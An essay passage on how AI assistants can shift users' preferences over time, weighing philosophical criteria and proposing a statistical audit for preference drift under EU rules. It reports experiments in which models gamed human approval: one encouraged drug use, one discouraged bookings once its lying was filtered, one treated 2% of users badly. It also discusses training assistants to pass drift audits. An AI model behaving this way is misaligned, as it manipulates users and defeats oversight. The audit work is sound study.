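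The model is less helpful for judging whether an agent has taught her the right things. The target fixes every preference before the conversation starts, so teaching can only uncover them. The shopping tasks in *AcCoRD* work similarly, because its designers derive the preferences from a product that satisfies them. But a real beginner has no such target. If a shop with too many deep-treaded boots explains treads to her, she may leave with a firm preference for deep ones. Saracay and colleagues also assume that preferences never change once formed, though they acknowledge that real ones may be less stable.

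### Is the user glad afterwards?

Suppose an assistant teaches a user, Tom, to enjoy short answers. He asks it about history, his car and his medicines. At first he rates long answers 7 out of 10 and short ones 4. The assistant shortens its answers week by week, and after three months he rates short answers 8 and long ones 5. He may have learned that most of the extra length was padding, or he may have lost patience with qualifications that he needs.

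The simplest test is to ask Tom whether he is glad about the change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran call this *reflective endorsement*. Their measure, D_refl(τ; θ_T), is a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, τ, judged by the standard he holds at the end, θ_T. A policy passes only if this dissatisfaction stays below a chosen limit. Tom now prefers short answers, so the policy that changed his preference would pass.

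But the assistant helped to produce θ_T. If it had made Tom impatient, he would be just as glad. In 2019 the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the same problem for "nudges", which are small changes to how choices are presented. Nudges are supposed to leave people better off in their own judgement, but a nudge can meet that condition by changing their judgement.

Sharma and colleagues' grading instructions for their study of Claude conversations have a related limitation. To separate value distortion from legitimate value development, the grader looked for users who felt "talked into" a moral position, resented having deferred to the AI, or later rejected a view they had adopted from it. It also required explicit evidence that the AI had caused the shift or the regret. This avoids attributing to the assistant a change that came from elsewhere, such as the user's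 therapist. However, these all depend on the user noticing the influence and objecting to it, so a user who adopts the assistant's moral views and is happy to keep them would show none of the signs.

Philosophers have discussed similar cases as *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster started from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox's preference adjusts to what he can get, without his deciding to change it. Elster contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own desires. One of his conditions for autonomous preferences is that a change in the available options should not reverse a person's ranking of two things, as when someone who preferred x to y comes to prefer y merely because x has become unavailable.

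Tom preferred long answers while he could get them and short ones once he couldn't, so his preference looks adaptive. But Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both options and learned which he prefers should not change his mind again when the old option returns. To test this, the company could bring back long answers for a few weeks. If Tom returns to them, he had probably just got used to what was available. If he still prefers short answers, he may have learned something, though a lasting loss of patience would have the same effect.

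In a 2009 article, Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement separates these from the irrational ones. This seems right for many ordinary lives. A woman who moves to a town without a theatre and comes to love hill walking has nothing to correct. But her town gains nothing from the change and did not help her reflect on it. Tom's assistant may earn higher ratings because his preferences changed, and he may also use it to think the change over.

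Tom's endorsement of the change would therefore be only weak evidence in its favour, whereas his regret would be strong evidence against it, because the assistant has had months in which it could have brought him round.

### Preferences about preferences

Tom might enjoy short answers and still wish he didn't. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt argued that the ability to have desires about one's own desires distinguishes persons. He imagined two addicts who crave the same drug. One is content with his craving, while the other wants his desire to stop to be stronger than the craving. They may behave identically, so we could not tell them apart from a record of their choices.

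Asking Tom whether he wants to be someone who prefers short answers is therefore different from asking how much he likes them. An assistant that gives him what he enjoys could be working against what he wants to enjoy. Carroll and colleagues recognise that their model captures such wishes only indirectly, because the score R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) covers an action and its effect on the outside world, but not the user's move from one standard to another. They suggest that later models could score that move too. Tom might then give 4 points to a short answer but −20 to becoming someone who cannot finish a long one, or +10 to becoming someone who gets to the point faster.

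An assistant can influence these wishes too, for example by praising Tom's efficiency until he is proud of it, but they are probably harder to change than his ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that people's broad wishes for an AI can last for years, and wishes about what kind of person to be probably last at least as long. So it makes sense for a company to ask about them before the assistant has had time to affect them.

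### Does every self have to agree?

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't rely on the later self alone. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that a person with standard θ would expect to give to everything that happens under policy π. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

As before, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and Θ is the set of standards the user might come to have. The condition means that no version of the user would prefer that the assistant had done nothing. When several policies meet it, the full rule, ParetoUD, selects one that is also *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other policy that meets the condition is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one.

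If doing nothing means leaving Tom's answers long, his scores per answer are:

| Policy | Earlier Tom | Later Tom | Unambiguously desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 7 | 5 | Yes, by definition |
| Short answers | 4 | 8 | No, because the earlier Tom objects |
| A short answer with the long one a click away | 7 | 8 | Yes |

Replacing the long answers fails under ParetoUD. If the earlier Tom would be as happy with a short answer that expands into a long one, that design passes, and ParetoUD prefers it to long answers alone. The rule compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores, so it never adds scores across selves. This is an advantage over real-time scoring. Carroll and colleagues point out that all seven other objectives they compare can leave at least one self worse off than if the system had not existed.

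The rule's main weakness is that it often permits only inaction, as in Carroll and colleagues' examples of Bob, Derek and Diana. Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule because inaction always satisfies its condition and it would often recommend inaction in real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and add that if no action is clearly good, the developer should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

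Every self the user could become also has a veto, however unlikely that self is. Suppose some way of using the assistant could make Tom want only long answers and feel insulted by the extra click. That version of Tom would veto the third design, even if the real Tom never comes close to becoming him. A more capable assistant can change people in more ways, so Θ is larger and the assistant has fewer permitted policies.

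The rule does permit some influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's present self and both possible future selves agree that remaining undecided is the worst outcome, so the assistant may persuade Taylor to take up either career. The rule doesn't determine which one. Carroll and colleagues would break such ties arbitrarily for now and suggest looking for a better method. Until there is one, whoever designed the assistant has some say over Taylor's career.

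Even when a user's selves agree on a change, the assistant may use objectionable means to bring it about. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a user drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores his current intake at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and drinks two. His original self scores two units at 0. His anxious self scores two units at −5, but would score one unit no higher. ParetoUD therefore permits the assistant to frighten him, a result that Carroll and colleagues class as hard to assess.

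### Weighing one self against another

One could give each self a weight instead of a veto. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* introduces the problem with the choice of whether to take an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain is and how much you value staying dry and having your hands free. The same reasoning is harder to apply when you decide whether to have a child, because becoming a parent may change what you value, and it isn't clear whether your present or future values should count.

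In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that they should all count. A person should decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves, and may to some extent choose the weights. For Tom, write w_0 for the weight of his earlier self and w_1 for that of his later self. The advantage of short answers over long ones is then

w_0(4 − 7) + w_1(8 − 5) = 3(w_1 − w_0).

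With equal weights the two kinds of answer tie, and otherwise the self with more weight wins, so the result depends on how we choose the weights. If we weight each self by how long it lasts, the later Tom will eventually win because he will be around for years, which brings us back towards real-time scoring.

Pettigrew's theory is also about people who choose for themselves, whereas an assistant that chooses for Tom can give him the later preferences that favor its choice. A small w_1 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If w_1, the weight on the later Tom's preferences, is one quarter, he must prefer short answers by more than nine points for them to score higher overall, which is close to the largest difference a ten-point scale allows.

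Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests a better way to decide how much an earlier self should count. Carroll and colleagues based their Derek example on a case in which Parfit imagines losing his youthful ambition to be a poet, though he hasn't decided that poetry matters any less. The ambition was not conditional on his continuing to want it. He asks whether the old desire still gives him a reason to write. Many people think past desires don't matter, but this may be because most desires are conditional in this way. Someone who wants to swim this afternoon usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it by then.

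Tom's wish for long answers was probably of this kind, since he wanted them only while he found them useful or enjoyable. Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order fast food was different, because she made it for the times when she would want fast food. When a user states a wish, an assistant could ask, "Should I still do this if you change your mind?" The answer wouldn't settle how much the user's earlier wishes should count, but it would help a company tell a passing taste from a lasting commitment.

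### One privileged standard

A developer might instead replace θ_0 in the formula for the frozen record with a single standard, θ*. The natural candidate is the user as he would be with better information or judgement. The philosopher Richard Brandt described an ideal judge as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth thought such a judge would have to know everything. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

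This handles part of Tom's case well. Suppose one in fifty short answers about medicine leaves out a warning that matters to him. The present Tom doesn't know this, so it can't affect his rating. An informed Tom might want long answers about his medicines and short ones about history, a combination neither of his actual selves asked for.

But a developer cannot ask the informed Tom what he prefers. They would have to infer it from the actual Tom's behaviour, which requires knowing what kinds of mistake he makes. Carroll and colleagues mention a weak chess player who seems to be trying to lose if we assume that people play well. Similarly, Tom may skip long answers because he finds them useless or because he is tired. Researchers have shown that behaviour alone cannot in general separate a person's goals from his errors.

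Someone also has to choose the standard, because the scores don't determine it. Bob and Diana have identical scores, yet most people would protect Bob from conspiracy content and many would let the trainer nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single system that might face either user. Any rule based only on the scores must give the same result for both, so if these common judgements are right, the result will be wrong for one of them. Including whatever makes the cases different in the scores might avoid this, but Carroll and colleagues argue that in practice nobody could elicit everything that matters, and that similar scores could easily arise in cases we judge differently.

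If the developer chooses θ* for Tom, the developer's idea of a good answer replaces his, and the developer may favor short answers because they cost less to produce. If Tom chooses θ* himself, he judges by whatever standard he has that day.

There may also be no version of the user who is both informed and neutral enough to judge a change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argued that some experiences cannot be valued beforehand, because people can learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and having it changes what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, everyone who has accepted the change recommends it, but their recommendation is of little help because they now have a vampire's preferences. Paul suggested that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

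Tom can read a short answer in ten seconds and decide whether he likes it. Months of confiding in an AI companion might be different, because the experience would already have changed any user who was informed about it in this way. A company could still ask a new user Paul's question honestly. It could explain that people who use the companion for a few months often come to want it more, and ask whether the user wants to find out if they will too.

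### How the change came about

Tom's assistant could have told him in the first week that it was going to try shorter answers, explained why, and gone back whenever he asked. Or it could have shortened them without telling him because short answers are cheaper. His scores would be the same either way, but most people would object only to the second, which suggests judging the process as well as the result. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Tom's answers long to stop him from discovering that he liked short ones would be preventing a legitimate change.

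Nora Ammann proposes that the legitimacy of a value change depends largely on how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. She offers this as a starting point for a fuller account. Her criterion distinguishes the two versions of Tom's story, since he could have stopped the open experiment at any time.

One difficulty is that people sometimes choose a process because they can't easily stop it. Students on some language courses promise to speak only French for a month. If they grow fond of French as a result, few people would call that change illegitimate. The students knew what they were agreeing to, which suggests that control at the start can sometimes make up for a lack of it later.

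Kanwal and Tran offer a more detailed list. Besides reflective endorsement, they propose four constraints on how an AI system may change a person:

- *Inner coherence* means that the system should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another for long. Tom's taste for short answers would be a problem if he also wanted to understand his illness and short answers kept him from doing so.
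- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences away from a reference path.
- *Epistemic integrity* means that factual errors which shape the person's preferences should not grow. If Tom likes short answers because he believes that they leave out nothing important, and that is false, the assistant must not strengthen the belief.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* means that the less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep his options open. This favours keeping a long version within reach.

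Epistemic integrity is the easiest constraint to defend, because whether a short answer left out a warning doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is thin. In their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken ideas about how learning works changed which kinds of teaching the students preferred. The constraint would allow that change but forbid one caused by giving students mistaken ideas.

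Bounded influence needs more work because its budget penalises lessons that last. Kanwal and Tran write Δ_θ(t) for the distance from the reference path at time t. They allow a policy only if each distance stays within a limit, δ_max, and the sum of the distances stays within a budget, B. Suppose that in month one Tom's liking for short answers rises half a point above the reference path and stays there. The sum is 6 after 12 months and 12 after 24. With a budget of 10, the assistant passes in the first year and fails in the second, although the distance has not changed since month one.

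The limit δ_max is meant to control speed, but it applies to the size of the gap. If δ_max is 2, Tom may move two points in a day but never three, even over ten years. A speed limit would have to apply to the difference between Δ_θ(t) and Δ_θ(t−1).

The choice of reference path matters as much here as it did for measuring influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the comparison for education. They accept that a reference with no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction, because staying close to it would let the harm continue. They leave the budget, the limits and the distance measure open, and describe their constraints as one possible set. They also have the system pursue the person's true well-being within these constraints. Someone has to estimate that well-being, which partly brings back the privileged standard.

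One proposal is to set stricter requirements for acceptable preference changes when a system has more influence, which seems sensible. An assistant that leads someone to prefer shorter answers about the Tudors doesn't need the safeguards that a therapy chatbot needs.

Users also need to know about a change to control it. Most people who wrote with the biased autocomplete denied that it had influenced them, and warnings did not reduce the shift. A "stop" button is of little use to Tom if he never notices his answers getting shorter. The company could instead show him both long and short answers for a few days each month and have him choose one kind for the next month. He could then choose without having to detect any influence. But the company should offer the first comparison early, because once he has lost his patience for long answers, he will choose the short ones.

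## How could an assistant be audited for preference drift?

A monthly choice between long and short answers would help Tom, but it would not show the company how its assistant changes users in general. For that, the company would need to audit for *preference drift*, the gradual change in users' standards over weeks or months of use. One possible audit combines methods that researchers have developed separately. The combination is not an established procedure, so the table gives the origin of each step.

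| Step | What the company does | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Has new users rate a set of stored answers before they first use the assistant | Anchoring vignettes in survey research |
| 2. Random assignment | Gives some users its own assistant and others a neutral one, or makes them wait | Randomised experiments such as DeliberationBench |
| 3. Trigger | Writes down how large a drift will start a review | Carroll and colleagues' 2022 proposal for recommenders, which sets no threshold |
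| 4. Re-rating | Has everyone rate the stored answers again after one, three and six months | Research on response shift |
| 5. Direction test | Checks whether users have moved towards what the assistant supplies | Adapted from the 2022 proposal |

The difference between the groups estimates the influence of the company's design. If, after three months, users of the company's assistant rate the stored answers 0.8 points higher than at the start and users of the neutral assistant rate them 0.5 points higher, the estimated influence is 0.3 points. With a waiting group, the company would also have to ask which other assistants people used in the meantime.

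The company also has to keep collecting ratings from people who stop using the assistant. Suppose 200 users rate a brisk answer 4 and another 200 rate it 8, for an average of 6. If half of the first group leave because they dislike the assistant's brisk style, the average rises to 6.7 even though nobody's standard has changed. Comparing each user with her own baseline removes this false drift, but it misses real drift if the people who leave are those whose standards have moved away from the assistant's style. The company should therefore pay people who leave to complete the remaining rounds.

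### Choosing the trigger

Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest that a company list some preference changes it trusts, which they call "safe shifts", and flag for further investigation any recommender whose users' preferences move far from these. They propose doing this before release with simulated users, whereas the audit above follows real ones.

One sensible threshold for drift is the size of improvement the company would act on. If the company releases updates because they raise satisfaction by 0.3 points, a drift of 0.3 points could account for the whole gain.

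The company should also name one main measure in advance. If it checks ten independent sets of answers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Staff who choose the measure after seeing the results could find a drift that isn't there, or dismiss a real one as chance.

### How many users are enough?

A common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each of two groups:

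n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of average ratings across users, and δ is the smallest drift the company wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drift of size δ. If σ is 1.5 points and δ is 0.3, the company needs 16 × 2.25/0.09 = 400 users per group.

Adjusting for users' baseline ratings roughly halves the number of users needed per group, because it accounts for people who rate everything generously. If baseline ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, the adjustment removes 0.7² = 49% of the variance, and 204 users per group are enough.

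| Average drift to detect | Users per group without a baseline | Users per group with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 400 | 204 |
| 0.15 points | 1,600 | 816 |
| 0.06 points | 10,000 | 5,100 |

The smallest drift in the table matters because Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to treat 2% of its users badly and everyone else well. If 2% of users shift by three points and nobody else does, the average moves by only 0.06 points. An audit with 204 users per group would include about four of these people. The company should therefore also compare how many users in each group moved by more than, say, two points.

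A small audit can make an assistant look harmless. With 50 users per group and a baseline measurement, a measured drift of 0.3 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero. If only a statistically significant drift triggers a review, the company passes, and testing fewer people makes passing easier.

A stricter rule would require the company to show that the whole interval for drift lies between −0.3 and 0.3 points. With 204 users per group, an assistant that causes no drift would pass only about 60% of the time. With 400 per group and a baseline, it would pass about 95% of the time.

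### What Dana can't find out on her own

Dana could save some answers and re-rate them herself later. But if her two ratings of the same answer typically differ by 1.5 points through noise alone, she would have to rate about 200 answers twice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point shift in her standard. A full-point shift would be much easier to detect.

Even then, Dana would know only that her standard had changed. Without a control group, she can't tell whether the assistant, her new job or a competitor's product caused the change. She also sees only her own conversations, and may not know when the company updated the model. A company with thousands of users can detect a small average influence and trace it to a particular design, but it can't tell which individual users would have changed anyway. It also can't tell from the size of the drift whether Dana minds the change.

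### Which way did users move?

How worrying a preference shift is depends on its direction as well as its size. Carroll and colleagues point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A recommender may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. An assistant might similarly shift users toward preferring short answers, which take less computation to produce, or agreement, which is easier to give than good advice.

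An auditor could look for the pattern in their simulation, where all the users started with similar preferences. The recommender that planned ahead drew their preferences into one small region, while the preferences of users who saw random lists stayed more spread out and drifted towards a different region.

A drift towards whatever the assistant already supplies, or finds easy to supply, is therefore more suspicious than a drift in mixed directions. An influence incentive could produce the first kind, and the first kind also raises the assistant's scores without any improvement in service. To test for it, the company can record what share of the assistant's replies belongs to each style, and weight the drift for each style by that share. In this invented example, assistants A and B supply the same mix of replies, and the drift is measured against users of a neutral assistant:

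| Style of stored answer | Share of the assistant's replies | Drift among A's users | Drift among B's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk, no sources | 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Brisk, with sources | 25% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Long, no sources | 10% | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Long, with sources | 5% | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The simple average drift is zero for both assistants, so an audit that looked only at the average would find nothing. The weighted drift for A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.6 = +0.36. For B it is +0.02. A's satisfaction score would rise by about a third of a point even if its service stayed the same. The weighted drift also detects general leniency. If users became one point more generous about everything, it would be +1.

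This uses the distance measure that Carroll and colleagues used for recommenders, adapted to stored answers. The shares should come from the start of the audit, because many assistants adapt to their users. If users come to like brisk answers on their own and the assistant follows them, later shares would make it look as if the assistant had caused the change.

A positive result can also have innocent explanations. People often grow fond of what they know, and brisk answers may simply be better. The company could randomly assign users to a brisk version or a long-winded one. If each group comes to prefer the style it received, the assistant's style is probably shaping the preference. If both groups come to prefer brisk answers, they may have learned something about brisk answers regardless of which version they used.

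### Does asking change the answer?

Rating 40 answers makes people think about length and sources, perhaps for the first time. Hoeffler and Ariely found that choices with real trade-offs helped people settle their preferences, so collecting the baseline ratings may create some of the preferences they are meant to measure.

Both groups answer the same questions, so most of this effect cancels out when the company compares them. It doesn't cancel if the questions change how users respond to the assistant. For example, someone who has just rated answers with and without sources may notice when the assistant stops citing sources, and resist a drift in preferences that ordinary users would experience.

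The company can check whether the baseline questions themselves change the drift by adding two groups who skip them, a setup psychologists call a Solomon four-group design. Suppose that among people who answered the baseline questions, the final ratings average 6.8 with the company's assistant and 6.5 with the neutral one. Among people who skipped them, the averages are 7.1 and 6.5. The drift is 0.3 points in the first comparison and 0.6 in the second, so answering the baseline questions halved it. The extra groups need to be larger, because without baseline ratings the company can't adjust for people who rate everything generously.

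The wording of the questions can also affect the answers. When Kirk and colleagues followed up their 2023 survey, they showed each participant their own earlier description of an ideal AI. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether it still represented their preferences, then edited it until it did. This makes small revisions easy to see, but people may agree with a text partly because they know they wrote it. Asking for a new description before showing the old one would reduce that problem.

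### Could a developer train for the test?

If a company knows the stored answers, it could train its assistant to shift users' views of other answers but not of those. The booking model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did something comparable, though nobody planned it. When filtering stopped the model from lying, it began to discourage bookings instead.

An outside auditor could keep the stored answers secret, replace some of them each round and publish the retired ones so that others can judge their quality. A few answers must stay the same from round to round, or the auditor can't compare ratings over time. The assistant should also be unable to tell which users are in the audit, since it might treat them differently.

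Kroner Dale and colleagues advise against training models to match their benchmark. They treat no association with the polls, or a negative one, as a warning that calls for a closer look. A drift audit also works best as a warning, because training the assistant to minimise the measured drift would turn the measure into a target. Even a company that never trains on the result may reward staff for passing, which would give them a reason to look for easy ways to pass.

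### Would the audit punish teaching?

The audit would flag a good tutor, who changes students' preferences on purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation in their own method, which will penalise some harmless systems because no list of safe shifts can be complete. They also warn against systems that act to keep preferences static.

A trigger starts a review rather than imposing a penalty, so reviewers could then check whether users moved towards a standard that exists independently of the assistant. Suppose teachers rate a plain, well-argued essay 8 and an ornate, empty one 5. Students begin with the opposite ratings, and after three months with a tutor they rate the essays 7 and 6. The gap between their ratings and the teachers' has fallen from three points to one on each essay, which suggests they have learned something. Kroner Dale and colleagues also recommend combining their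 benchmark with tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

Many matters of taste have no such standard. Nobody can show that Tom's new liking for short answers about the Tudors is correct. In such cases the reviewers would have to consider how the change came about and whether the user could have stopped it.

### What companies do and what the EU asks

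Companies already have some of what they need for an audit. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations shows that a developer can screen more than a million conversations for possible harm, though the study had no baseline or control group. Kroner Dale and colleagues want developers to include DeliberationBench results in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Those results would be useful for measuring how a single conversation affects political opinions, but they would not capture slow changes in what users expect from an assistant.

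The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring more. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It gives particular weight to influence that occurs over several exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect.

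Gradual drift only partly fits this definition. Users often don't notice it, and it can affect millions of people. But a company could argue that the drift isn't strategic if the assistant merely gets users used to brisk answers.

Companies could also meet the measurement requirements without checking for preference drift. Signatories must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so a company could test how persuasive its model is without following any users over time. It must also define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, but other measures are optional. Surveys of a model's effects on people are listed only as one possible way to gather information.

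Signatories must monitor their models after release, and the first method the code suggests is collecting feedback from users. This is a weak check for drift, because users whose standards have moved towards the assistant will tend to report being satisfied. Other suggested methods, such as supporting independent research into a model's effects, are more promising. Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An outside group could use this access to run its own panel of users.

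A company need not provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks. If both models shift users' standards in the same way, comparing them would not reveal the shift.

Signatories are still working out how to apply the code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a discussion of how companies should identify harmful manipulation scenarios. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that at the next meeting, in July 2026, the EU's AI Office explained how data on real-world use could support monitoring.

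### The ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act itself has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- A company places the system on the market or puts it into service, or someone uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
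- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intends it. The European Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because these can game reinforcement learning from human feedback. The therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged drug use to earn approval, could therefore fall under the ban if a company released it. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people would not necessarily add protection, because it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation,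 and not gullibility alone.

Most preference drift would remain legal. The European Commission excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion from the bans, and it advises reading them narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Tom's impatience with long answers would not be covered unless it led to something like a serious medical mistake. A companion app that makes people emotionally dependent is a stronger case. The Commission uses a similar app as an example of psychological harm, which it notes can build up over time without being obvious at first.

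An audit could provide evidence for either side of a legal case. The European Commission doesn't hold companies responsible for changes that result from outside events they could not foresee, such as a user's depression after problems in her private life. A control group helps separate such changes from the assistant's influence. Regulators may also consider what a company could reasonably have foreseen and what it did to prevent harm.

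Deciding not to audit would be a poor defence for a company whose users became dependent, because the question is what the company could have foreseen. Some lawyers might still advise against an audit, since a company that had found users becoming dependent could hardly claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.
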